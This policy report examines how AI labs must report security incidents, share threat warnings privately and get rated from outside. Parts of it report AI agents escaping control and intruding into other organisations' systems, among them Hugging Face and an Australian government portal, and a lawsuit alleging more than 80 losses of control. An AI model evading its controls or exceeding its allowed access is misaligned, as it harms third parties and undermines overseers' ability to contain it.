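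The rule also covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them. If a lab's AI agents break into another organization's network, a publicly traded victim has to consider filing a notice, but the lab does not unless its own systems were also at risk.

### Anthropic, SpaceX and the companies still private

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta were already subject to the rule. Two more developers joined them in 2026. SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies as the owner of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) submitted its confidential draft registration on 1 June, and the public version followed on 26 October. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic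 opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports.

At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, counting the shares already issued. SpaceX had been worth about $1.77 trillion at its own offer price. A theft at xAI has to be material to SpaceX as a whole, including its rockets and satellites, before the company must tell investors. OpenAI and many smaller developers remain private, so the securities rule does not apply to them.

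The registration is the longest account Anthropic has given investors of what could go wrong. It runs to 335 pages, 93 of them on risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that intruders could reach its financial information, its models and other intellectual property, and its users' personal data. It named states, groups working for them, and insiders, who might include people hired under false identities or employees pressured by outsiders to hand over sensitive data. It also warned that misaligned behaviour by its own models in internal use could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

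Unlike the list of attackers in Anthropic's safety policy, the registration lists attackers that might succeed, without estimating how likely that is. Such broad warnings carry little legal risk. In the SolarWinds case, the judge also rejected the SEC's complaint about the company's risk warnings, because the warnings had alerted investors to the kinds of attack the company faced.

Vague warnings can still mislead if the incident they describe as possible has already happened. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys paid a $4 million penalty after the SEC accused it of describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data. Readers of any lab's registration should therefore ask whether the risks it presents as possible have already occurred.

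Once listed, a company must describe each year how it identifies and manages cyber risks, whether it uses outside assessors, and which managers and directors are responsible. Anthropic's annual reports will have to include this. Investors will be able to use the information mainly to decide whether to keep their shares, because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust that elects four of the seven directors.

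### The American critical infrastructure law

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The 72-hour period starts much earlier than the reporting period under the securities rule, which starts only once a company has judged that the incident matters to investors.

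No one has to comply with the act until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and was due to finish by October 2025 but moved the target to May 2026. A lab should check when the final rule applies before counting incident reporting under the act among its duties.

The draft would cover companies in the listed sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, about 316,000 organisations in all. A frontier lab would probably fall within the information technology sector. A substantial loss of confidentiality would require a report even if no one was harmed, so copied model weights should qualify. The reports would stay out of public records, and regulators could not base enforcement actions on them. Congress included these protections because companies would otherwise have a reason to report as little as possible.

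### European rules

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors. A company must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. Model developers are not on the list, but cloud providers and data centres are. Whether a lab that sells access to its models over the internet counts as a cloud provider is open to argument. This matters because the detailed rules for cloud providers treat an incident as significant if it can lead to the theft of trade secrets, such as closely guarded weights.

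The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to protect them with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to an outcome such as death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. If nobody has yet used stolen model weights, the theft qualifies only if it counts in itself as serious harm to property.

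The code of practice that accompanies the act settles the question for companies that sign it. Published in July 2025, the code sets deadlines for a first report that depend on what happened:

| Event in which the model was involved | Days allowed after the developer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights | 5 |
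| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

Under the code, developers should also send updates while an incident remains open and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The code has the clearest rule on stolen weights, but signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that has not signed must show that it complies with the act in some other way.

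Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and fine a company that gives misleading answers. In 2026 the Commission asked developers about their security. Unlike incident reports, such requests don't depend on a lab noticing a break-in. The public learns little from them directly, though, since the Commission must keep trade secrets in the answers confidential.

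### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold. Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

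The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The second is a developer losing control of a model, again only if this causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophe that a model helped to cause. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Only the fourth can apply before anyone has been harmed.

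New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers of a similar size. They must report an incident to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered stolen weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Amendments in 2026 brought the act much closer to California's, including its narrower definition of an incident.

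New York, like California, lets companies redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised annual summaries. Legislators therefore had little reason to fear that a wider definition would inform attackers. The narrow definition does more to spare companies paperwork, and possibly embarrassment, than to protect their security.

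In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes how its practices, including its response to incidents, match California's act and the European code. It accompanies the older Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI explains that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone checking whether OpenAI must report an incident has to start from the legal definitions.

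### One theft under every rule

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a large American lab finds that someone copied the weights of its best model the week before. The lab sells the model in Europe and has signed the code of practice. The thief took no customer data, no service went down, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy. After a week of investigation, the lab's directors conclude that the theft is material.

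| Rule | Must the lab report? | To whom | By when | Does the public hear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | Yes, if its shares are listed | Investors | 12 March | Yes |
| US critical infrastructure law | Probably, once the final rule applies | CISA | 4 March | No |
| NIS2 | Yes, if it counts as a cloud provider | National authority | 2 March, then 4 March | Only if the authority decides so |
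| AI Act, if the lab had not signed the code | Arguable, since nobody has come to harm | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | AI Office | 6 March | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody | None | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Nobody | None | No |
| Breach notification laws for personal data | No, on the usual reading | Nobody | None | No |

European data protection authorities complicated the last row in December 2024 when they said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A regulator might therefore treat stolen weights as stolen personal data, which a company must report within 72 hours. Labs should not assume that regulators will accept or reject this interpretation.

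If the lab were private, had never released the model in Europe and was not yet subject to CISA's rule, every "yes" in the table would become a "no". The lab could legally keep the theft secret from all governments and the public until somebody was injured or killed. This is most likely to happen with an unreleased model, because the AI Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and labs often use their most capable models only internally for months. The lab might still have to notify others under a contract, such as a cloud company or an investor, but they could be bound to secrecy too.

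Requiring a report only after an injury is also a poor rule because the lab can't see how the unauthorised copy is used. If a criminal group attacks a hospital in another country with it, investigators may never learn which model was involved, so the lab may never discover that it has to report. Even if it does, the report would come too late for the people it might have protected. Anthropic's proposal for federal regulation would remove this problem by classifying unauthorised copying as a critical incident without requiring injury.

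Labs can object that a tight deadline takes up engineers' time while an intruder may still be inside, and that early reports are often wrong. Agencies can largely meet this objection by accepting a short first notice and a full report later, as NIS2 does. The risk that the government's own files will leak is harder to address, but the first notice needs to include only the name of the stolen model and the time of the theft, and the thief already knows both.

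Reporting rules cover algorithmic secrets even less well. None of the AI laws mentions the theft of a training method, so a lab could have to report one only under the securities rule, the critical infrastructure law or the trade secret test in NIS2. California and New York would still not require a report of an intrusion like the one at OpenAI in 2023, in which nobody reached the weights.

### What labs disclosed in 2026, by date

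In 2026, AI companies had to report, or decide whether to report, incidents in which their own AI agents had entered other organisations' systems. Older laws did not foresee such incidents, and outsiders learned of them only after a delay.

| Event | Earlier date | Later date | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July | OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible | 5 days |
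| Claude models in the systems of three organisations | The earliest case was in April | Anthropic reported the cases in July | About three months |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki site | Spring | OpenAI confirmed it in September, after a Reuters report | Several months |
| OpenAI agents and an Australian government portal | OpenAI learned of it in August | OpenAI told the government in September | Less than two months |

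The first two rows draw on the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* and the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Five days is quick, but Hugging Face had already told the public that it had been attacked. Anthropic's three months are mostly a delay in detection, since it began looking for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. Better monitoring would have shortened the three months, while a deadline that runs from discovery would have made no difference.

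The wiki incident is the clearest case of OpenAI choosing not to disclose something its officials knew about, which The Business Times reported in *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also acknowledged some other cases, including one at the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. The European code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident doesn't fit clearly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

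OpenAI published a disclosure framework on 16 September to fill that gap. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning that a model has acted against its developer's intentions, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will take up to six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure, and up to 12 if the case needs a minor investigation. The third track, for larger investigations, takes longer. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues overrule them.

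OpenAI released six earlier cases with the framework on 16 September, and their dates give a rough measure of how much faster the new process should be. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates that include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so the public waited 114, 69 and 38 days to learn of those three cases. If the 12-day limit had run from discovery, the August case would have come out by 25 August.

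The third track has no fixed deadline, which weakens the promise for the cases that matter most. OpenAI expects to use it for complex cases involving third parties, and the Hugging Face attack and the Australian portal both involved them. Some delay is reasonable when the victim needs time to fix a weakness, as in coordinated disclosure. But OpenAI could still promise to tell the victim within a day or two and the public within, say, 90 days. It does say it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends.

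OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers incident response and disclosure in a separate part, after parts on containing models during research and monitoring them in use. This structure treats disclosure as one of the company's safeguards, but it remains voluntary and OpenAI can revise it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company is also working on ways to report safety and security incidents to the US government, and Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported cases months after the fact.

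California's attorney general thinks that OpenAI has disclosed far too little. He sued the company on 16 November, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an extensive and transparent effort since July, including detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out over a problem common to every major lab.

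The state sued under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has tested the claims, and "lost control" could cover anything from a trivial lapse to a serious intrusion. If the number of cases really is 80, though, the public has heard about only a small part of the total. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if someone dies or is injured, so most of the 80 cases may never have required a report.

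### What breach notification laws achieved

The best evidence on mandatory reporting comes from laws that require a company to tell people when someone has obtained certain information about them, such as a social security number together with a name. California's law took effect in July 2003, and by 2018 every American state had one. Because states adopted the laws at different times, researchers could compare states with and without them.

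*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches reduced the resulting identity theft by 6.1% on average. The estimate is based on complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The laws could have had this modest effect in two ways. People who receive a notice can cancel cards and watch their accounts, and companies that expect to send embarrassing notices can spend more on preventing breaches. Complaints are an imperfect measure, however, because a notice may prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored, making the laws look less effective than they are.

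There is less evidence on the two routes. In 2007, a clinic at Berkeley's law school interviewed a small number of corporate security chiefs, who said the laws had made it easier to get money and attention from senior managers. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Lillian Ablon, Paul Heaton and colleagues, 2016), a RAND survey of American adults, found that 62% of those who had received a notice accepted an offer of free credit monitoring, but only 11% stopped dealing with the company. A lab that fears many customers would leave after an honest notice is therefore probably too pessimistic.

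Listed companies seem to hide their worst cyberattacks. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, compares attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and others later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for withheld ones. If both figures applied to the same attack, a company would lose less on average by withholding it whenever the chance of exposure was below about 19% (0.7 divided by 3.6). But the researchers concluded that managers withheld the more severe attacks, and a severe attack might lower the share price by nearly 3.6% even if the company announced it. Withholding would then have the smaller expected loss unless exposure was almost certain. The study predates the SEC's 2023 rule, which was meant to change that calculation by adding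 the threat of enforcement.

These results apply only partly to AI labs. If the law requires notice, the pressure on management should work the same way for stolen weights as for stolen customer records. But notice protects people only when its recipients can act on it, and an ordinary citizen can do little about a stolen model. A government can open an investigation, warn hospitals and utilities, or look for criminal use of the model, and other labs can check whether the same intruder has broken into their systems. For stolen weights, a fast confidential notice to governments and other labs would probably prevent more harm than a public one, while public notice would do more to make labs spend on security beforehand.

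## Sharing threat information privately

A lab that finds traces of an intruder has good reason to warn other labs, which may be the next targets, but a public warning also reveals to the intruder what the lab has noticed. Compulsory reports mostly go to governments and don't reach other firms. Many industries have therefore built private channels between firms, and AI labs have started to do the same.

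### How one warning reaches the other banks

Firms in the same sector usually exchange threat information through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. In 1998, a US presidential directive encouraged industries to form these centers, and the financial sector's, FS-ISAC, opened the following year. It is funded by fees from its members, which are several thousand banks, insurers and payment companies. Members send the threat information they gather to the center's analysts, who can pass it on without naming the sender.

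Each warning carries a label that limits who may see it. Most groups that share threat information use the Traffic Light Protocol, under which only the people who receive a red message may read it. Recipients may share an amber message within their own organisation and with clients who need it, a green message with the wider security community, and a clear message with anybody. No technical control stops a recipient from forwarding a red message, so the labels work only as long as members fear losing access.

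Suppose a regional bank discovers at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday that someone has entered a payments server with a supplier's stolen password. By 10:30, its staff have sent FS-ISAC the intruder's internet address and the supplier's name. FS-ISAC's analysts remove details that point to the bank, check for similar reports, label the warning amber and send it out at noon. A larger member finds the same address in its records from the previous Friday, closes the account involved and tells FS-ISAC. The analysts now know that the intruder is targeting the supplier's customers, and they send a more urgent notice at 4 p.m.

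A late warning protects fewer banks. If the intruder attacks five new banks a day out of 50, and 60% of the banks that get a warning act on it in time, a warning at the end of the first day protects 27 of the remaining 45 banks, while one at the end of the fifth day protects 15 of the remaining 25.

The bank's warning described the attacker and almost nothing about the bank's defences. A lab can likewise warn its rivals without revealing its network layout or alarm rules. But a lab may find it harder to stay anonymous. Thousands of banks could have sent that warning, whereas among six labs, mentioning a cloud provider may be enough to identify the sender.

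### Why firms hold back

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models how sharing affects security budgets. A firm on its own spends on security until another dollar would save it less than a dollar. When firms share information, each benefits from part of what the others spend and can reach the same protection for less money. Each therefore cuts its budget, and the firms end up better protected only if what they learn from each other outweighs the cuts. The firms still gain overall, but each would gain most by withholding its own information while the others shared theirs, and if they all reason this way, sharing stops.

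A lab can be tempted to receive warnings without sending any. In a hypothetical group of six labs, sending a warning costs a lab $1 million in staff and lawyers' time and saves each of the other five $3 million. If all six send one, each is $14 million ahead. A lab that sends none while the others do is $15 million ahead.

A group of labs that shares threat information can exclude any member it catches withholding a warning. If sending a warning costs $1 million and an excluded lab misses one later round of sharing worth $14 million, withholding pays only when the chance of getting caught is below about 7%. If the warning would reveal an embarrassing break-in, with a one-in-ten chance that the news leaks and drives away $45 million of business, the expected cost of sending it rises to $5.5 million. Withholding then pays unless the chance of getting caught exceeds about 39%. Other labs rarely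 learn that a warning was withheld. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI took about 15 months to become public.

### The 2015 American sharing law

Governments can also reduce the legal risk of sharing warnings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, distinct from the agency CISA) exempts American companies from antitrust liability for exchanging cybersecurity information and keeps what they give the government out of public records, as Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains. Sharing a document does not waive its trade secret protection or legal privilege. According to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, the law also creates no duty to share or to act on a warning, so a company need not fear that receiving one will expose it to a lawsuit.

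Congress originally passed the law for ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, was restored on 12 November, and lapsed again briefly before being renewed on 3 February 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* says the latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. A defence bill passed by the House would extend the law to 2035, but the Senate voted in July not to start debating its own version. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has held up a separate, longer renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech. After the November elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain. A lab whose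 sharing agreement relies on the law should check that the law is still in force.

It is hard to tell how much the protections matter. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the 2025 lapse seemed to have had limited effect on sharing. That is a weak test, since the lapse lasted six weeks and companies could expect Congress to repair it. The February renewal covered the gap retroactively, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

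The law also fits AI imperfectly. It protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An intruder's internet address is plainly a cyber threat indicator, but it is less clear whether a list of customers who seem to be copying a model qualifies. Meserole told Congress that clearer guidance on this kind of copying would be especially valuable.

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security set up a new council for talks with critical industries, but without the liability protection that its predecessor had offered. The security chief of the health sector's ISAC said executives had relied on that protection when they discussed weaknesses candidly, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

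### The proposed AI-ISAC and government channels

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an ISAC for AI with two other federal offices. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. A private organisation had already announced its own "AI-ISAC" in October 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). The two are apparently separate, since Andersen was still discussing the federal body four months later.

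Some of the people who would use an AI-ISAC doubt that it is needed. IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's centre, argued for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole also preferred to adapt existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than starting a new institution. Both speak for bodies that a new centre might displace. Their argument is still convincing for ordinary break-ins, since the criminals who attack a lab also attack other technology companies. It is weaker for ways around a model's safeguards, which mainly concern the few companies that build such models.

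Governments already have several voluntary channels with labs:

| Channel | Who takes part | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department | Individual frontier developers, each under its own arrangement | Information about new models, including access for security tests |
| CISA's playbook of January 2025 | CISA's industry and foreign partners | Incidents and flaws involving AI systems |
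| Gold Eagle, launched in July 2026 | The US Treasury, CISA, the Pentagon, infrastructure operators and software groups | Flaws in widely used software, many of them found by AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that let it test their models | Test results, some of which it publishes |

Most of this is about what models can do or flaws in other people's software, and little is about who is attacking the labs. Britain also has a general exchange where companies share threat information, which the government set up in 2013 and the National Cyber Security Centre later ran. What AI labs have told either British body in confidence is not public.

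The US government opened Gold Eagle quickly but left much about it undecided. At launch the White House had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By August it was sorting incoming reports and removing duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Industry groups say it depends on the 2015 law's protections.

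### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel between the labs themselves is the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information the agreement covers. The first is flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards or tamper with its training. The second is attempts to access or manipulate models without authority, and who might be behind them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A lab that caught an intruder looking for weights could warn the others under the second category, but it wouldn't have to.

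The agreement also limits how members may use what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says they can use it to improve detection, fix their own weaknesses, test models or plan for incidents, and only for safety and security. So a member that infers from a warning that a rival has a far better model should not use that knowledge to plan its products. Outsiders cannot tell how the forum would enforce this because the full agreement is not public, as the forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out.

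In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. By May the forum was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements" at the member firms. It has not said how many warnings members have shared or when, and it has given no example of one lab warning another about a break-in. The claims are believable, because the companies would have little reason to maintain a useless arrangement, but they come from a body the same companies fund.

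### Warnings about copied models

More is public about adversarial distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its models this way through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms corroborated some of its findings. In April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about copying through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part and the others declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

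On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce while working on a task. It counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, and had stopped the campaign by 28 July, 64 days before the public post. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI passed its findings to the forum and to government channels, but doesn't say when. Private sharing would have given other labs a useful early warning if they heard in the first week, but little or no advantage over the public post if they heard in late September.

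Independent researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and found related weaknesses at all three, which they reported privately before publishing. The labs needed to know about these weaknesses, which fell under Swire's Information Sharing case until they were repaired. OpenAI could then say more in public. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, reports that in an internal test the success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54% against an earlier model to 0.2% against its successor. Separately, Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days.

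Outsiders cannot check who was responsible for the distillation campaign. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. China's commerce ministry had rejected similar American accusations three weeks earlier, saying they had no factual or legal basis. Accusations from two labs look more credible than an accusation from one, but both may rest on the same records if the labs have been pooling their evidence.

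Copying is probably the easiest threat for rival labs to share information about, because the suspected culprit competes with all of them and a lab can report a copying campaign without admitting carelessness. A lab that reports a disloyal employee or an unlocked server bears nearly all the embarrassment itself. Success in sharing information about copying is therefore poor evidence that labs would tell each other about such failures.

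### Leaks, rivals and outsiders

A hub collects information that an attacker would otherwise have to steal from each member, so it becomes a target. In January 2024 intruders got into an online tool that CISA had used to collect security plans from American chemical plants, though the agency found no evidence that they had copied anything. Wider sharing also creates more opportunities for a leak. If each person again has a 1% chance of exposing a secret in a year, an unrepaired flaw known to 20 people at one lab has an 82% chance of staying secret that year. If 20 people at each of six labs know about it, the chance falls to 30%. Labs should therefore share signs of an attacker freely but keep flaws in their own networks out of the hub, unless other members have the same flaw and can repair it.

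The members are also competitors. A warning about an attack on an unreleased model reveals that the model exists, and a list of suspicious customers is commercial information. Competition law gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove such information, along with details that would have made the warning useful. The forum says it has built legal protections against this problem, but Meserole was still asking for official guidance in June 2026, more than a year after the agreement.

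Developers outside the forum, including xAI and most European, Chinese and smaller companies, do not get the warnings. An intruder who finds the six members well prepared can move on to one of these, much as car thieves in Mexico moved to unprotected states. The forum planned a pilot with other frontier companies in February and in May was still working to expand. Admitting Chinese labs would be awkward because members accuse some of them of the attacks, and smaller labs may have little to contribute at first. But they use much of the same software, and the bigger labs could easily send them a green-labelled version of each warning.

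Voluntary sharing can also weaken compulsory reporting. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if joining a private exchange requires them to report to regulators. That concern is reasonable for near misses and early signs, but a lab should not be able to satisfy or avoid a reporting duty by telling its competitors about a serious theft.

The public cannot see whether this private sharing works. The forum could publish how many warnings its members sent each year, how many hours each warning took to reach the other members, and how often a recipient found the same attacker in its own systems. It could do so without naming a member or describing an attack.

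## Scoring a lab's security from outside

People who cannot see a lab's private reports can still study the systems it exposes to the internet and the documents it publishes. Commercial rating services score the exposed systems, mostly for customers and insurers, while researchers and non-profits score AI companies on the documents. Both kinds of score are easy to quote and compare, but the people who compute them have no access to the lab.

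### How rating services work

An outside-in rating is a security score that a service computes from what it can observe on the internet, without the rated company's cooperation. Two of the best-known services are Bitsight, which scores companies from 250 to 900, and SecurityScorecard, which grades them from A to F. Buyers use the ratings to choose suppliers and price insurance (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*). EU law requires financial firms to monitor their technology suppliers continuously, so a bank that uses a lab's models has a reason to buy a rating of the lab.

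According to SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, the service maps the internet addresses and domain names that a company owns or uses, observes the machines at those addresses, and assigns a score that reflects how closely each observation is associated with past incidents.

A scoring service collects its evidence without trying to break in. It can see whether a company's public server runs software with a known flaw and how long the company takes to install the fix. It can check whether the company's mail settings make it easy for strangers to forge its messages. It can also detect infected machines when they send spam or contact servers that criminals control. Services search for leaked passwords too, and Black Kite's *Review on 3rd Party Cyber Risk Assessment and Scoring Tools* (2018) lists underground forums, black markets and sites where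 people post stolen text among the sources.

The last step is a weighted sum, or something close to it. The table uses invented numbers to show how two services could score one company from the same observations.

| Area | Result out of 100 | Weight at one service | Weight at another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of installing fixes | 60 | 40% | 30% |
| Mail settings | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Signs of infection | 100 | 30% | 10% |
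| Leaked passwords | 40 | 20% | 50% |
| Total score | | 71 | 57 |

If both services also mistook a neighbour's infected machines for the company's, lowering its infection result to 50, the scores would drop to 56 and 52.

Real formulas also have to handle missing observations. For example, a company that does not use a particular mail security mechanism cannot pass or fail the checks on it. Hanad and colleagues studied a commercial rating service's data on 5,188 organisations and found that fewer checks tended to apply to low scorers. A low score may therefore be based on little evidence.

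### Whether the ratings predict breaches

Liu, Sarabi and colleagues ran the best-known academic test in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015). They collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network. Five were signs of poor management, such as websites with security certificates that browsers do not trust. Most of the others tracked how many of the organisation's addresses appeared each day on public blacklists for sending spam, hosting fraudulent pages or scanning other networks. They matched these measurements to more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from August 2013 to the end of 2014, then trained a program on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones. The program flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and 10% of those with no reported incident.

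The signs of poor management were the weakest predictor on their own, although they added a lot to the other data. Statistics on the organisation's blacklist record were the strongest. Among these, how long bad periods lasted and how often they came back mattered more than the number of addresses involved. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's people and processes change slowly, so its past speed in cleaning up is a good guide to its future.

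When breaches are rare, most of the companies the program flags will not have one, even though it detects 90% of those that will. If 20 of 1,000 companies (2%) have a breach this year, the program will flag 18 of them, along with 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 flagged companies, or 15.5%, will have a breach, compared with two of the 884 it does not flag, or about 0.2%. An insurer with thousands of policies can make good use of that difference, but a customer who drops a supplier because of a flag will avoid a breach only about one time in six. The paper also reports a stricter setting, with 88% detection and 4% false alarms, where 31% of the flagged companies would have a breach.

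The 2% in this calculation is realistic. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched Bitsight's ratings to its clients' insurance claims and notifications from 2018 to 2021, comparing each company's rating at the start of a year with its incidents during that year. Its study, *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, covers 12,000 organisations and reports incidents in 2.35% of company-years.

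| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 and above | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

If 1.5% of companies in the top band had an incident in a year, about 7% of those in the bottom band would, leaving 93% without one. The study includes only about 375 incidents, so the figure for the bottom band may come from few cases. The overall rating ranked only fifth among the 14 predictors that passed the test, and the speed of installing fixes ranked first. Bitsight said it would use the results to adjust its formula.

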